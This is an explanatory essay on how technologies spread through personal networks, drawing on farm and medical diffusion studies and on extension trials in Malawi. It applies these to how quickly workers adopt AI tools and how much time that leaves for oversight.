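# Interpersonal diffusion and the pace of AI deployment at work

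## What is interpersonal diffusion, and why might it slow AI at work?

Interpersonal diffusion is the spread of a technology through people who already use it and show it, describe it or teach it to others. Research on the process took shape in the 1940s with studies of American farmers, and the spread of hybrid seed corn in Iowa is still the classic case. Interpersonal diffusion may also affect how fast people take up artificial intelligence (AI) in their jobs. If it does, and if it is slow, employers and governments may have more time to learn to supervise AI than its technical progress alone would suggest.

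### Hybrid corn in Iowa

Hybrid corn came out of the experimental stage around 1927. According to the encyclopedia article *Agricultural Innovation*, the hybrids yielded 20 percent more than older varieties, coped better with drought and suited mechanical harvesters. But the extra vigour lasted only one generation, so farmers had to buy seed every year instead of saving it from their best plants. Seed salesmen promoted the hybrids heavily, and so did extension services, the public or private bodies that send advisers to teach farmers new methods.

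Bryce Ryan, a sociologist at Iowa State, wanted to know why some farmers switched quickly while others held back. His research assistant, Neal Gross, interviewed farmers in two communities, Scranton and Grand Junction, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*. In 1943, the two men published their results, which covered 259 farmers. Much of what later readers know about the study comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers, who based his general theory of diffusion partly on it.

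Rogers (2003) reports in *Diffusion of Innovations* that all but two of the 259 farmers adopted the seed between 1928 and 1941. Only 10 percent had adopted it by 1933, but 40 percent had by 1936, and nearly everyone else followed in the next five years. In *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, a later bulletin on the same research, Ryan and Gross called the seed's acceptance "extremely rapid and complete" compared with that of other practices scientists recommended. But they also found that some farmers were using it ten years or more before others.

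Farmers heard about hybrid corn long before they planted it. Rogers puts the average gap between first hearing of the seed and deciding to adopt it at about nine years, but this is hard to reconcile with his own dates. More than half of the farmers had not adopted by 1936, so a typical farmer adopted around then or a little later, and nine years earlier the seed had barely left the experimental plots. The figure would fit better if it measured the time until a farmer planted only hybrid corn. Every farmer in the study first tried the seed on part of the land, usually about an acre, and the average farmer took another three or four years to switch completely.

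The typical farmer first heard of hybrid corn from a salesman, but when Ryan and Gross asked what had persuaded them, farmers named neighbours most often. Salesmen mattered more to farmers who adopted early, and neighbours to those who adopted later. The early adopters tended to have bigger farms, higher incomes and more schooling, and they made more trips to Des Moines, the state's largest city. Rogers concludes that farmers' exchanges of personal experience "were at the heart of diffusion".

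That conclusion is stronger than the data behind it. Ryan and Gross never asked which other farmers each person had learned from, as Rogers points out, so nobody can trace the seed from one farm to the next. They also relied on what people remembered in 1941 about choices that some had made more than a decade before. Sutch (2008), however, argues in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption of Hybrid Corn* that hybrid corn had no clear economic advantage as late as 1936. Sutch attributes the early adoptions largely to a government publicity campaign under Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, who had founded the leading hybrid seed company and still had money in it. Sutch attributes much of the later adoption to the droughts of the mid-1930s. If Sutch is right, some farmers were sensible to wait, because the seed did not yet pay. The two accounts can overlap,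 since a farmer who saw a neighbour's hybrid corn survive a drought was also learning from the neighbour.

Iowa's farmers sometimes took less than a decade to adopt something new. For a weed spray introduced in 1944, the average time to adoption ranged from 1.7 years for the quickest group to 3.1 years for the slowest, according to *Agricultural Innovation*. One explanation it gives is that farmers who have already adopted many new things adopt the next one faster.

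### The same terms in an office

Adoption is the decision of one person, team or firm to use a technology, and diffusion is the rise of adoption across a population over time. For example, at an insurance company with forty claims handlers, one handler, Maria, adopts a chat assistant when she decides to use it to draft her letters to customers. The practice diffuses as the number of handlers who draft letters this way climbs from one to twenty-five over the next year.

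Some of the twenty-five may have started because head office sent a memo, or because they read about the assistant at home. Others started because they saw Maria finish her letters by lunchtime and asked her how. Only those who started because of Maria or another colleague count towards interpersonal diffusion.

Social learning is narrower and means changing one's belief about a technology, or one's way of using it, because of other people's experience. Suppose Maria tells the man at the next desk that the assistant often gets policy dates wrong, and from then on he checks every date. This is social learning whether or not he was already a user. Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, contrasts it with two other ways adoption can spread. A person may adopt after contact with someone who already has, which Young calls contagion, or may adopt once enough of the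 group have done so. Of the three, only social learning requires evidence that the technology works, so its pace depends on how long results take to appear and how many of them a cautious person wants to see.

Depth of use is how much of a worker's or firm's activity involves the technology. A handler who asks the assistant to tidy one awkward letter a week and a handler who uses it for every letter, file summary and first estimate of a claim have both adopted it, but they differ in depth. The Iowa farmer with a single trial acre and the farmer who planted only hybrid corn differed in the same way. Surveys can easily miss this difference. In 1954, when Rogers was a doctoral student, he interviewed an Iowa farmer who explained at length the unusual ways he used a weed spray, and Rogers simply ticked "adopter" on the questionnaire.

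Diffusion often follows an S-shaped curve, in which the share of people who have adopted barely rises at first, then climbs steeply, then levels off. Learning between people would produce this shape. Early on, there are few users to learn from. In the middle, there are many users and many people who have not yet started, so the two groups meet often. Towards the end, hardly anyone is left to persuade. Rogers places the take-off at about 10 to 20 percent adoption, when he thinks personal networks come into play. But the shape alone is weak evidence of such learning. Adoption among farmers who never spoke to each other could follow the same curve if the seed became worth buying on a few farms first, then on most, and finally on the last few.

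The share at which the line finally levels off, its ceiling, can also be very low. Rogers describes a health worker in Los Molinas, a Peruvian village of two hundred families, who spent two years trying to persuade households to boil their drinking water and won over eleven. Local custom held that boiled water was for the sick, and the women who did boil it included one whom villagers regarded as sickly and another whom they treated as an outsider. Their neighbours did not take them as models, and the practice never spread on its own.

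### What AI at work is, and what it means to oversee it

Workplace AI currently comes in roughly three forms. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions and draft text in reply to typed requests. AI features inside office software do similar work in the inbox, document or spreadsheet a person already has open, so using one may take only one click. AI agents carry out a task over many steps with little human input. In the insurance office, an agent might read a claim, look up the policy, write to the customer for a missing receipt and prepare the payment.

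Oversight means the rules, checks, records and competent people that allow humans to notice and correct what AI systems do. For the claims handlers, it might consist of a rule that a person reads every refusal before it goes out and a log of which letters the assistant drafted. Someone also has to know the policies well enough to spot a clause the assistant invented. Oversight differs with the form of AI. A handler who uses a chat assistant sees each answer as it arrives, but one who hands a claim to an agent may see only the finished payment.

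### The argument from slow learning

Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that "reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation". The programmer Kent Beck replied in a newsletter essay that change seldom happens on command, using the Iowa farmers as his example. He argues that adoption "follows social lines, not technical analysis", with people taking up a tool when they see others like themselves using it, and that success stories from peers do more to spread it than better models do. Beck expects the change in how programmers work to take a decade. He thinks slow adoption also has a benefit, because it gives a community time to find any hidden flaws in a new idea. Beck has long experience of persuading programmers to try new methods, but he is arguing by analogy and offers no workplace data. Still, his essay contains most of the parts of a more general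 argument about AI and oversight, which runs as follows.

1. People at work take up AI largely by learning from other people.
2. Such learning is slow compared with the growth of AI capability.
3. The risks that matter depend on that uptake.
4. Those responsible for oversight use the delay.

The argument depends on all four. If they hold, slow learning between people gives employers, regulators and researchers more time to oversee AI.

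The claim that people take up AI by learning from others is causal, so it could be false even if colleagues talk about AI all day, provided that something else determines when they start. Iowa's farmers each decided for themselves, but Rogers notes that in factories, schools and government offices it is more common for the group to decide together, or for a few people in authority to decide for everyone. He adds that decisions by authority generally bring the fastest adoption, although people may get round them in practice. Individual and authority decisions can also combine, as in his example of seat belts. A 1966 law required belts in all new American cars, but drivers still chose whether to fasten them. Similarly, an employer who buys an AI licence for every member of staff may have complete adoption on paper, while each worker still decides how deeply to use it.

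Whether learning is slow enough depends on how fast people learn compared with how fast AI changes. In Iowa the seed took five years to reach 10 percent of farmers, and ChatGPT is only four years old. At the corn growers' pace, most workers would still be waiting to hear how their neighbours had got on with tools that had since changed several times. But corn growers had only one harvest a year to learn from, while Maria's colleague can judge within seconds whether a drafted letter reads well. He may need much longer to find out whether it was right, if the mistake surfaces only when a customer complains. So people could learn that a tool is useful sooner than they learn where it fails, and oversight depends mainly on their knowing where it fails.

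The premise about risk concerns which harms depend on ordinary workers adopting AI. A claims handler who refuses a valid claim because the assistant invented a clause can only make that mistake by using the assistant, and such mistakes become more common as more handlers use it for more of their work. A criminal can use AI to write malicious software whether or not anyone in the insurance office has adopted it. Slow adoption therefore gives extra time only against harms like the wrongly refused claim, and the argument's importance depends on how large a share of the total harm they make up.

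Finally, somebody has to use the time that slow diffusion allows. Safety measures are innovations too, and they can spread slowly even when the evidence for them is good. Rogers gives the example of scurvy, which killed more sailors on long voyages than warfare did. In 1601 an English captain, James Lancaster, gave lemon juice every day to the sailors on one of his four ships. They stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other three ships had died by the halfway point. The British Navy did not adopt citrus juice for its crews until 1795, and Britain's merchant fleet followed in 1865.

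## What have studies of farmers shown about learning from neighbours?

The Iowa farmers said neighbours had persuaded them to plant hybrid corn, but their interviewers never asked which neighbours. From the 1990s, economists tried to find out who learned what from whom. They worked mostly in India and Africa, where new seeds and methods were reaching villages that researchers could survey several years in a row. They found good evidence that farmers learn from one another, but it is less certain how much of the pace of adoption this explains, and the amount seems to differ a lot between crops.

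### What there is to learn

Hearing about a new seed is easier for farmers than learning to grow it well. High-yielding varieties of wheat and rice reached Indian farmers in the late 1960s, at the start of the Green Revolution, but they paid off only with the right treatment. Rosenzweig (2010), in *Microeconomic Approaches to Development*, describes getting the amount of fertiliser right as the main challenge with most such seeds.

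Foster and Rosenzweig (1995), in *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others*, turned this problem into a model. There is a best amount of fertiliser, the farmer does not know it, and profit falls with the square of the error. A farmer who is four kilos out therefore loses four times as much as one who is two kilos out. The ideal amount also shifts from season to season with the weather. After each harvest the farmer can work out what would have been ideal that season, but this is only a rough guide to the next one. In a simplified form of the model, the profit a farmer can expect per acre is:

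expected profit = A − s − 1 / (1/v + n/s)

Here A is the profit from using exactly the right amount, v is the variance of the farmer's first guess (roughly, its average squared error), s is the variance of the seasonal shifts, and n is the number of past trials the farmer has learned from. Nobody can foresee the weather, so the loss s never goes away. The last term is the profit lost by not knowing the best amount, and it shrinks with every trial, quickly at first, then more slowly. A neighbour's trial adds as much to n as the farmer's own if the two farms are alike and the farmer can see exactly what the neighbour did; otherwise it counts as a fraction of a trial.

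Suppose the right amount earns 100, v and s are both 36, and the old seed earns a safe 50. With no trials, a farmer can expect only 28 from the new seed. Expected earnings rise to 46 after one trial, 52 after two, 55 after three and about 61 after ten. A farmer learning alone could expect to earn 22 less than with the old seed in the first season, 4 less in the second, and more only from the third. The gains would not outweigh the early losses until the seventh season. A farmer who had watched a neighbour plant for two seasons would start at 52 and could expect no loss.

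Farmers who can learn from their neighbours' results have a reason to wait, but if everybody waits, nobody plants the new seed. Foster and Rosenzweig found signs of this in India. According to Rosenzweig, farmers whose neighbours had large landholdings, and so were likely to try the seed, were less likely to adopt it at first than farmers with the same amount of land elsewhere. In simulations of the model, farmers with better-educated neighbours also adopted later but then learned faster. Learning from neighbours can therefore delay adoption at first and speed it up later.

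Foster and Rosenzweig's evidence for the model came from three years of records on a nationally representative sample of rural households. They concluded that not knowing how to manage the new seeds was a significant barrier to adopting them, and that the barrier fell as farmers gained experience. They could measure this because they looked at profits, which would not rise each year if farmers were planting the seeds simply because everyone else did.

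### Acting alike without learning from each other

Records of who adopted and when are much weaker evidence of learning than data on profits. In one imaginary village, the land scores 4 for quality and every farmer uses 40 kilos of fertiliser an acre. In another, the land scores 2 and every farmer uses 20 kilos. Each farmer may use 10 kilos per point of quality and ignore the neighbours, or may use 5 kilos per point plus half of whatever the neighbours use. The second rule gives 20 plus 20 kilos in the first village and 10 plus 10 in the second, so both rules fit perfectly. The difference matters because an adviser who persuades a few farmers to use more fertiliser will also raise the amount that others use only if farmers follow the second rule.

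The economist Charles Manski named this the reflection problem in 1993. The group's average behaviour is made up of its members' behaviour, so the two move together, like a person and their mirror image, and researchers cannot tell from the match which is causing the other.

The difficulty remains even with better data on friendships, because similar people tend to be connected, a pattern called homophily. Farmers who like to experiment may befriend each other. Two such friends could buy the same seed in the same year without discussing it, and this would look like influence to a researcher with a map of the village's friendships.

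People may also be responding to the same outside event. In *Medical Innovation Revisited*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) borrow an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people on a street all put up umbrellas when a shower starts because of the rain, not because of each other. Farmers might similarly be responding to a price rise, a drought or a seed that has just become worth buying.

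The best-known argument of this kind is about hybrid corn itself. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches fitted S-shaped curves to the spread of the seed in different parts of the United States, and found that it spread faster and levelled off at a higher ceiling where it was more profitable. Burke, Fournier and Prasad (2007) recall that many economists thought this had refuted sociologists' theories about social ties, but add that more recent research gives reason to take such ties seriously. Griliches's result is a problem for the view that social ties alone set the pace, but it does not show that farmers ignored their neighbours. When a seed raises yields a great deal, the farmer next door can see the benefit more clearly, so high profits could speed up adoption partly by making learning easier.

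In the mid-1950s the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied how 125 doctors in four small Illinois cities began to prescribe tetracycline, a new antibiotic. They asked the doctors which colleagues they went to for advice and discussion, and checked prescription records to find when each doctor first used the drug. Their book, *Medical Innovation*, became a standard source for the view that doctors influence one another to adopt new drugs.

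Van den Bulte and Lilien reanalysed the same data and added a record of advertising. Lederle, which launched the drug under the brand name Achromycin, had budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the country in its first year on sale, on top of visits from salesmen. "We swamped them with Achromycin", one salesman said. Van den Bulte and Lilien measured this effort by counting the pages of advertising in three medical magazines each month, giving older pages less weight.

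The analysis used four measures of each doctor's exposure to colleagues who had already adopted. Before advertising was included, all four had a positive effect, which suggested contagion, although one was significant only at the 10 percent level. The odds that a doctor with the greatest exposure would adopt in a given month were two to three times those of a doctor with none. After advertising was included, none of the four effects was significant and two were slightly negative, but Lederle's advertising had a significant effect.

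This is a strong reason to stop citing the Illinois doctors as proof of contagion, but it doesn't show that there was none. The advertising figure was the same for every doctor in a given month, and it rose during much the same months as the number of colleagues who had adopted. The correlations between the two were around 0.7 to 0.8, so the data can hardly separate their effects. Researchers have continued to disagree about these doctors, and some later work has again found that their network played a role. The doctors' own accounts resemble those of the Iowa farmers. Fifty-seven percent credited salesmen with first interesting them in the drug and 7 percent credited colleagues, but when asked who had influenced them most, 38 percent named salesmen and 20 percent named colleagues.

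Tetracycline was also unlikely to show much social learning, because it closely resembled antibiotics that doctors already used and they could soon see whether a patient was recovering. Studies of other medical products have found contagion even after accounting for marketing. Iyengar et al. (2011), in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, found that its strength depended on how heavily the earlier adopter used the product. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption* found a small effect among physicians in Manhattan, with contagion adding about 11 percent to the effect of marketing.

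### Pineapples, wheat and sunflowers

Some researchers have avoided much of this difficulty by looking for behaviour that only learning would produce. In the Akwapim South district of Ghana, farmers who had grown maize and cassava for nearby cities were switching to pineapples for export to Europe, which meant using fertiliser intensively for the first time. For *Learning About a New Technology*, Conley and Udry (2008) asked farmers whom they knew and talked to about farming, and surveyed their fertiliser use and harvests every six weeks. Because farmers planted at different times, Conley and Udry could compare what a farmer did before and after a particular contact harvested.

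One study of pineapple growers examined how farmers responded when their contacts' profits were well above or below what they would have expected given the growing conditions. When a contact who used more fertiliser did surprisingly well, the farmer tended to use more at the next planting, and when a contact who used less did surprisingly well, the farmer tended to use less. Farmers were also more likely to change their fertiliser use when contacts who used about the same amount did surprisingly badly. Newcomers to pineapple reacted much more strongly to contacts' results than experienced growers did. Farmers gave more weight to results from experienced growers and from people about as wealthy as themselves.

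Conley and Udry then ran the same test on maize and cassava, which everyone in the district already knew how to grow, and found no sign of learning. This makes their earlier result hard to explain by anything other than learning. They did not decide who talked to whom, and they had to estimate what each farmer expected, so some unmeasured condition shared by friends could still have misled them. But that condition would have to move farmers towards a friend's amount of fertiliser just after the friend had a good harvest, affect newcomers more than veterans, and have no similar effect on maize and cassava.

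Where a technology is already familiar, neighbours may have little to teach. Conley and Udry mention a trial in western Kenya in which researchers gave some farmers information about how profitable fertiliser was. Neither the farmers' own experience nor their neighbours' had much influence on how they used it. Rosenzweig describes another Kenyan fertiliser trial, in which farmers with more schooling or experience made no more profit than others. He points out that the seeds were not new and the experimenters had fixed the dose, so farmers had little left to get right. He thinks knowledge and skill matter most when a technology is new and people can settle their doubts about it only by using it, or when misusing it is costly.

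Learning from neighbours is also harder when farms differ. Munshi (2004), in *Social learning in a heterogeneous population*, compared wheat and rice in India during the Green Revolution. The early high-yielding rice was more sensitive to each farm's conditions than the wheat, and the rice-growing regions were more varied. A neighbour's good rice harvest might therefore have been due to the soil on that farm. As expected, wheat growers responded strongly to their neighbours' experience, while rice growers did not and relied more on their own experiments.

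Soil, weather and markets also differed between the wheat and rice regions, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised trial. But UC Davis reports a similar pattern from a later trial of maize seed, where network effects were weaker in villages whose farms varied more in their conditions. Farmers there who received a packet of seed to try were 10 percent more likely to buy and plant it in the next main season. If the same holds for AI, a claims handler should learn more from another claims handler's use of an assistant than from an accountant's.

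Bandiera and Rasul (2006), in *Social Networks and Technology Adoption in Northern Mozambique*, found evidence that farmers are tempted to wait for others to try a new crop. They compared farmers' decisions to grow sunflowers, which were new to the area, with the decisions of their family and friends. Knowing more growers was associated with a higher chance of adopting among farmers who knew few, but a lower chance among those who knew many. Farmers who were already well informed about sunflowers paid less attention to what others did.

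Farmers with many sunflower-growing friends could learn by watching them for another season instead of testing the crop themselves, which would explain why these farmers held back. Homophily cannot easily explain this, because it would make friends more alike, and Rosenzweig notes that imitation and social pressure cannot easily explain it either. Bandiera and Rasul observed these networks rather than experimenting on them, so other differences between farmers with few and many such friends could have contributed.

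### One informed contact or two

One reason learning from neighbours is slow, according to Munshi (2008) in *Information Networks in Dynamic Agrarian Economies*, is that information has to pass from one neighbour to the next, which takes time even if every farm is the same. The delay depends partly on how many informed contacts a farmer needs before adopting, which is one in simple contagion and two or more in complex contagion.

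The difference is easiest to see in a small village. Say that six farmers, Ann, Ben, Cal, Dee, Eve and Fay, have the following links:

- Ann talks to Ben and Cal, who also talk to each other.
- Ben and Cal both talk to Dee.
- Dee talks to Eve.
- Eve talks to Fay.

An adviser trains Ann and Fay in a new method. If one informed contact is enough, Ben and Cal learn it from Ann, and Eve learns it from Fay, in the first season. Dee learns it in the second, and the whole village then knows it.

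Now suppose that a farmer needs two informed contacts. Ben knows Ann, but none of his other contacts has learned the method, and Cal is in the same position. Eve knows only Fay, and Dee knows nobody who has learned it. So nothing happens in the first season, and because nothing has changed by the second, nothing ever will. Other choices of whom to train give different results:

| Farmers trained | One informed contact is enough | Two informed contacts are necessary |
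|---|---|---|
| Ann and Fay | Everyone knows after two seasons | Nobody else ever learns |
| Ann and Ben | Everyone knows after three seasons | Cal learns, then Dee, and then it stops |
| Ben and Eve | Everyone knows after one season | Dee learns, then Cal, then Ann, but never Fay |

The adviser could train any of fifteen pairs. Under simple contagion, the method reaches the whole village whichever pair is chosen. Under complex contagion, six pairs teach nobody else, and no pair reaches everyone, because Fay has only one contact.

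Sadoulet (2016), in *Review of Theories of Learning for Adopting*, points out that contagion models describe how behaviour passes between people without any explicit theory of learning. Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, offer such a theory. Learning takes time, and asking questions can be embarrassing, so a farmer who knows only one informed person may not ask, expecting to hear too little to be persuaded. On this account, people need more informed contacts when a method's results are noisy or when they expect little benefit from it. They may need only one informed contact to learn a plain fact, such as whether a firm is hiring.

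Beaman and colleagues tested these ideas in 200 villages in Malawi, where a government adviser often covers 30 to 50 villages and few farmers ever take part in extension activities. Advisers therefore train a few farmers in the hope that others will learn from them. Researchers call a person trained in this way a seed. In this study, the trained farmers learned pit planting, in which farmers sow maize in shallow pits that hold water, instead of on ridges. Only 9 of 4,004 farmers had used the method the year before. It raised yields by about 44 percent for the trained farmers who adopted it.

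Advisers trained two seed farmers in every village, and the researchers randomly assigned 50 villages to each of four ways of choosing them. In the first group, the advisers chose as they normally would. For the other three, the researchers had interviewed people in more than 80 percent of households about whom they consulted on farming, and they used computer simulations to pick the pair. The second group got the pair that would spread the method furthest if farmers needed two informed contacts, usually two people at the centre of the network. The third got the best pair for simple contagion, in which one informed contact is enough, and this was typically one central farmer and one nearer the edge. The fourth method also assumed that farmers needed two contacts, but used the locations of houses as a cheap substitute for the network. It tended to pick poorer farmers who were not central.

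The table gives results for farmers other than the seeds. The first row shows the averages for the advisers' usual choice, and the other rows add the estimated differences to those averages. The third-year figures cover only 141 villages because work in one district started a year late.

| Way of choosing the two seeds | Villages with any other adopter, year 2 | Same, year 3 | Other farmers using pits, year 2 | Same, year 3 |
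|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's usual choice | 42% | 54% | 3.8% | 7.5% |
| Two central farmers | 67% | 85% | 7.4% | 11.1% |
| One central, one outlying | 58% | 73% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Location of houses | 53% | 73% | 7.6% | 8.8% |

In the villages with two central seeds, the share of farmers using pit planting rose from almost zero to about 11 percent in three years, somewhat faster than hybrid corn reached 10 percent in Iowa. But the lead of 3.6 percentage points over the advisers' usual choice was statistically significant only in the second year. The gap was the same size in the third year, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

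The evidence is firmer on whether the farming method spread at all. Villages with two central seeds were 25 percentage points more likely than the usual-choice villages to have another adopter in the second year and 30 points more likely in the third, and both differences were significant. With the other two ways of choosing seeds, villages were about 19 points more likely to have another adopter in the third year, but those differences were significant only at the 10 percent level. These results do not show that two central seeds did significantly better than either of those alternatives.

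In about 45 percent of the usual-choice villages, surveyors found no one besides the seeds who had adopted pit planting after three years. Beaman and colleagues think such villages are unlikely ever to adopt it widely. They may be right, but the figure probably exaggerates how often pit planting failed to spread, because in most villages the surveyors interviewed only about 30 households, including the seeds. If 2 percent of farmers in a large village had adopted it, a sample of that size would miss all of them more than half the time. This does not undermine the comparison between groups, since the surveyors sampled all the villages in much the same way.

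Whether Malawi's farmers needed two informed contacts is harder to establish. In the simulations of simple contagion, where one informed contact is enough, at least 85 percent of villages had some visible spread by the second year, whichever farmers were the seeds. The actual figures were much lower and depended on the choice of seeds, as they did in the simulations of complex contagion, where farmers need two. A lack of conversation does not seem to explain the low figures, because about 18 percent of farmers talked about pit planting with a trained seed each year.

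The researchers could also account for homophily by comparing farmers in similar network positions, since chance determined whose contacts were trained. After one year, knowing two trained seeds raised a farmer's chance of having heard of pit planting by 8.4 percentage points compared with knowing none, while knowing one made almost no difference. In the second year, farmers who knew two were 3.9 points more likely to have adopted it, against 1.2 points for those who knew one. The difference between knowing two seeds and knowing one was significant for awareness but not for adoption (p = 0.16). By the third year, even farmers who knew two seeds were no longer significantly more likely to have adopted the method. There is therefore reasonable evidence that two contacts spread awareness better than one, but only weak evidence that they did more to increase adoption.

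Giving a new technology first to well-connected farmers may also be unnecessary if others can see the results for themselves. Dar and de Janvry found that demonstration plots cultivated by randomly selected farmers improved knowledge as much as giving the technology to more central farmers did.

Lack of knowledge was probably not the main obstacle in Malawi. An adviser had trained the seed farmers in pit planting, and they got a gift worth about eight dollars if they used the method in the first year. Only 30 percent of them did, and the share barely changed afterwards. Digging the pits is hard work, especially in the first year, and advisers recommended the method only for flat land. Since most farmers with training and the offer of a reward still chose not to dig, many of their neighbours would presumably have made the same choice, however many informed people they knew.

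## How far can trainers and advisers speed up adoption?

An extension service can help farmers learn about a new practice without waiting for a neighbour's results, but it rarely has enough advisers. *Grounding AI in practice*, by Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju, gives the recommended ratio as one adviser per 500 farmers and the actual ratio in many countries as about one per 5,000. Salaries take most of the budget, leaving little for visits or training. In Malawi in 2009, 56 percent of advisers' posts were vacant and the average adviser was responsible for about 2,450 households, according to *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi*, a summary from J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials. At one household per working day, an adviser would need about ten years to visit them all.

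Extension services therefore depend on farmers teaching farmers, as in the Malawi network trial.

### What evaluations of extension found

From the 1970s the World Bank promoted a strict version of this arrangement, called training and visit (T&V). Advisers attended regular training sessions and then visited a few "contact farmers" on a fixed timetable, usually every two weeks. The contact farmers were supposed to pass the advice on to other farmers. Bindlish and Evenson (1997), in *The Impact of T&V Extension in Africa*, reported very high returns in Kenya. Gautam and Anderson (1999) reanalysed the Kenyan data in *Reconsidering the Evidence on Returns to T&V Extension in Kenya*. After correcting errors and allowing for regional differences, they could not establish that the system had paid off.

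Farmer field schools tried to teach fewer people more thoroughly. A group of perhaps 25 farmers met every week through a growing season, often around a trial plot, and learned to judge for themselves when insects were bad enough to need spraying. In *Sending Farmers Back to School*, Feder, Murgai and Quizon (2004) found no significant effect on yields or pesticide use in Indonesia, for graduates or their neighbours. Waddington and colleagues (2014) reviewed studies from many countries in *Farmer Field Schools for Improving Farming Practices and Farmer Outcomes* and found that graduates' yields rose by about 13 percent on average, but neighbours who had not attended generally gained nothing. A likely reason is that a season's practice in judging a crop is hard to pass on in conversation. If so, a field school has to enrol nearly everyone it wants to reach, which few governments can afford.

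Mobile phones let advisory services that are short of staff reach more farmers, because sending one more message costs almost nothing. *Realizing the potential of digital development* (Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach, 2019) combined trials from sub-Saharan Africa and India and found that phone advice raised yields by 4 percent and the odds of adopting recommended inputs by 22 percent. If 20 percent of farmers would have used an input anyway, a 22 percent rise in the odds takes the share to about 23 percent. This may be good value for money, but it is a small change.

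AI assistants can tailor their answers more closely than text messages can. Davis and colleagues report that one assistant, FarmerChat, reached more than 165,000 farmers in the year to March 2025, though this is a count of users, not of farms that changed their methods. Davis and colleagues doubt that such tools can replace advisers, who build trust partly by drinking tea with farmers, praying with them or dancing at their meetings.

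### Who teaches, and for what reward

BenYishay and Mobarak (2019), in *Social Learning and Incentives for Experimentation and Communication*, tested whether it matters who teaches and whether they are rewarded for it. Their trial also took place in Malawi but is separate from the network trial. It covered 168 villages, including 48 comparison villages where nobody taught the new methods. Summaries that give the number as 120 leave out the comparison villages. The method taught was pit planting in four dry districts and Chinese composting in four wetter ones. Chinese composting turns the remains of the maize crop into compost after harvest.

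The researchers trained the government adviser for each of the 120 villages and assigned the villages at random to three kinds of teacher:

- In 25 villages, the adviser taught the farmers directly.
- In 50 villages, the adviser trained one "lead farmer", a literate early adopter whom the community saw as a leader.
- In 45 villages, the adviser trained five "peer farmers", whom the village regarded as ordinary and who did not have to be literate.

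About half the teachers of each kind could also earn a reward. In the first year they earned it if villagers' average score in a test on the method rose by 20 percentage points, and in the second if adoption rose by 20 points. Advisers could win a bicycle, lead farmers a large bag of fertiliser and peer farmers a packet of legume seeds each. Rewards were worth at most about $80 per village for each kind of teacher, so the five peer farmers shared the amount a lead farmer could earn alone.

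The table shows how many percentage points higher adoption was after two years than in the comparison villages. The main figures are from the trial's working paper, *Social Learning and Communication* (2014), and the figures in brackets are J-PAL's for the same trial.

| Who taught | Pit planting, no reward | Pit planting, reward | Composting, no reward | Composting, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
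| Adviser | 2.2 | 5.5 (0) | No detectable effect | 19.0 (12.6) |
| One lead farmer | Close to 0 | 6.3 (7) | No detectable effect | 14.4 (27.5) |
| Five peer farmers | Close to 0 | 10.2 (14) | No detectable effect | 26.1 (39.1) |

Advisers did better than lead farmers at spreading compost in one set of figures and worse in the other. This isn't surprising, since only about a dozen villages had an adviser with a reward, and those were split between two methods. But peer farmers with a reward did best in both sets, and teachers without a reward achieved little. Even in the best result for pit planting, more than four in five farmers were still using the old method after two years.

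Rewards worked partly by getting peer farmers to learn the methods themselves. Without a reward, they knew barely more after their training than similar untrained farmers elsewhere. With one, their test scores were about 20 points higher. J-PAL reports that 39 percent of peer farmers held at least one demonstration or training session without a reward, and 81 percent did with one. Earlier models of social learning mostly assumed that farmers see their neighbours' results without effort from anybody. Here a peer farmer had to attend training, try the method and call a meeting, while other people got most of the benefit. BenYishay and Mobarak also checked whether rewards made peer farmers less believable, and found that villagers rated the rewarded ones as more honest and knowledgeable.

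Who could earn a reward was decided at random, so this is strong evidence that rewards increased adoption, but weaker evidence that they left farmers better off. Rewards spread composting even more successfully than pit planting, yet composting produced no significant rise in yields. For pit planting, BenYishay and Mobarak estimate a gain of $77 per household in the first year, against a cost of $17. But that estimate implies that the pits more than doubled the yields of farmers who used them, whereas the network trial found a gain of about 44 percent. At 44 percent, the first year's benefit would only just cover the cost, although that cost includes the researchers' surveys and farmers can reuse the pits.

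The evidence that a teacher should resemble the learner is also less direct. Villagers talked to lead farmers more often than to peer farmers, and rated them as more trustworthy and better at farming. Peer farmers' one advantage was that 43 percent of villagers thought the average peer farmer's land was similar in size to their own, compared with 34 percent for lead farmers. Among rewarded peer farmers, those whose land was most like other villagers' persuaded the most people. According to the 2019 article, sharing a group, such as a church group, also helped.

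The study did not randomly assign farm sizes, and five peer farmers might have beaten one lead farmer because there were five of them. To check the effect of numbers, BenYishay and Mobarak compared large villages with peer farmers to small villages with a lead farmer, where the number of teachers per household was about the same. Rewarded peer farmers were still 23 points ahead. This fits Munshi's finding that Indian rice growers learned little from neighbours whose land differed from theirs. A farmer with one acre and no ox-cart may trust the lead farmer completely but still doubt that the lead farmer's results apply to their own farm.

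### Training and champions at work

Unlike an extension service, an employer can put a tool on every worker's screen on the same day, pay people for the hours they spend learning it and make its use part of the job. Many employers run AI courses. Some appoint "champions", workers who learn a tool early and help their colleagues with it, much as lead and peer farmers were supposed to. AI vendors also send engineers to work inside client firms, where they connect the tool to the client's systems and show staff how to use it.

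Randomised evidence on champions and vendors' engineers is hard to find. If the results from Malawi carry over, a champion in the insurance office should be another claims handler rather than the most technically gifted person, and should get time or pay for helping. A vendor's engineer is paid to teach but has never handled a claim, so may be good at getting the tool running but less good at convincing a handler that it suits the work.

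Access alone can get most people to try a tool. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, found that 82.1 percent of the customer service agents who received an AI assistant used it at least once, though only 6.2 percent used it in every chat. No method in Malawi came near that level of adoption, but digging pits is much more work than glancing at a suggested reply. The agents who used the assistant most tended to be newer to the job and to have lower customer ratings, so they probably had the most to gain from it.

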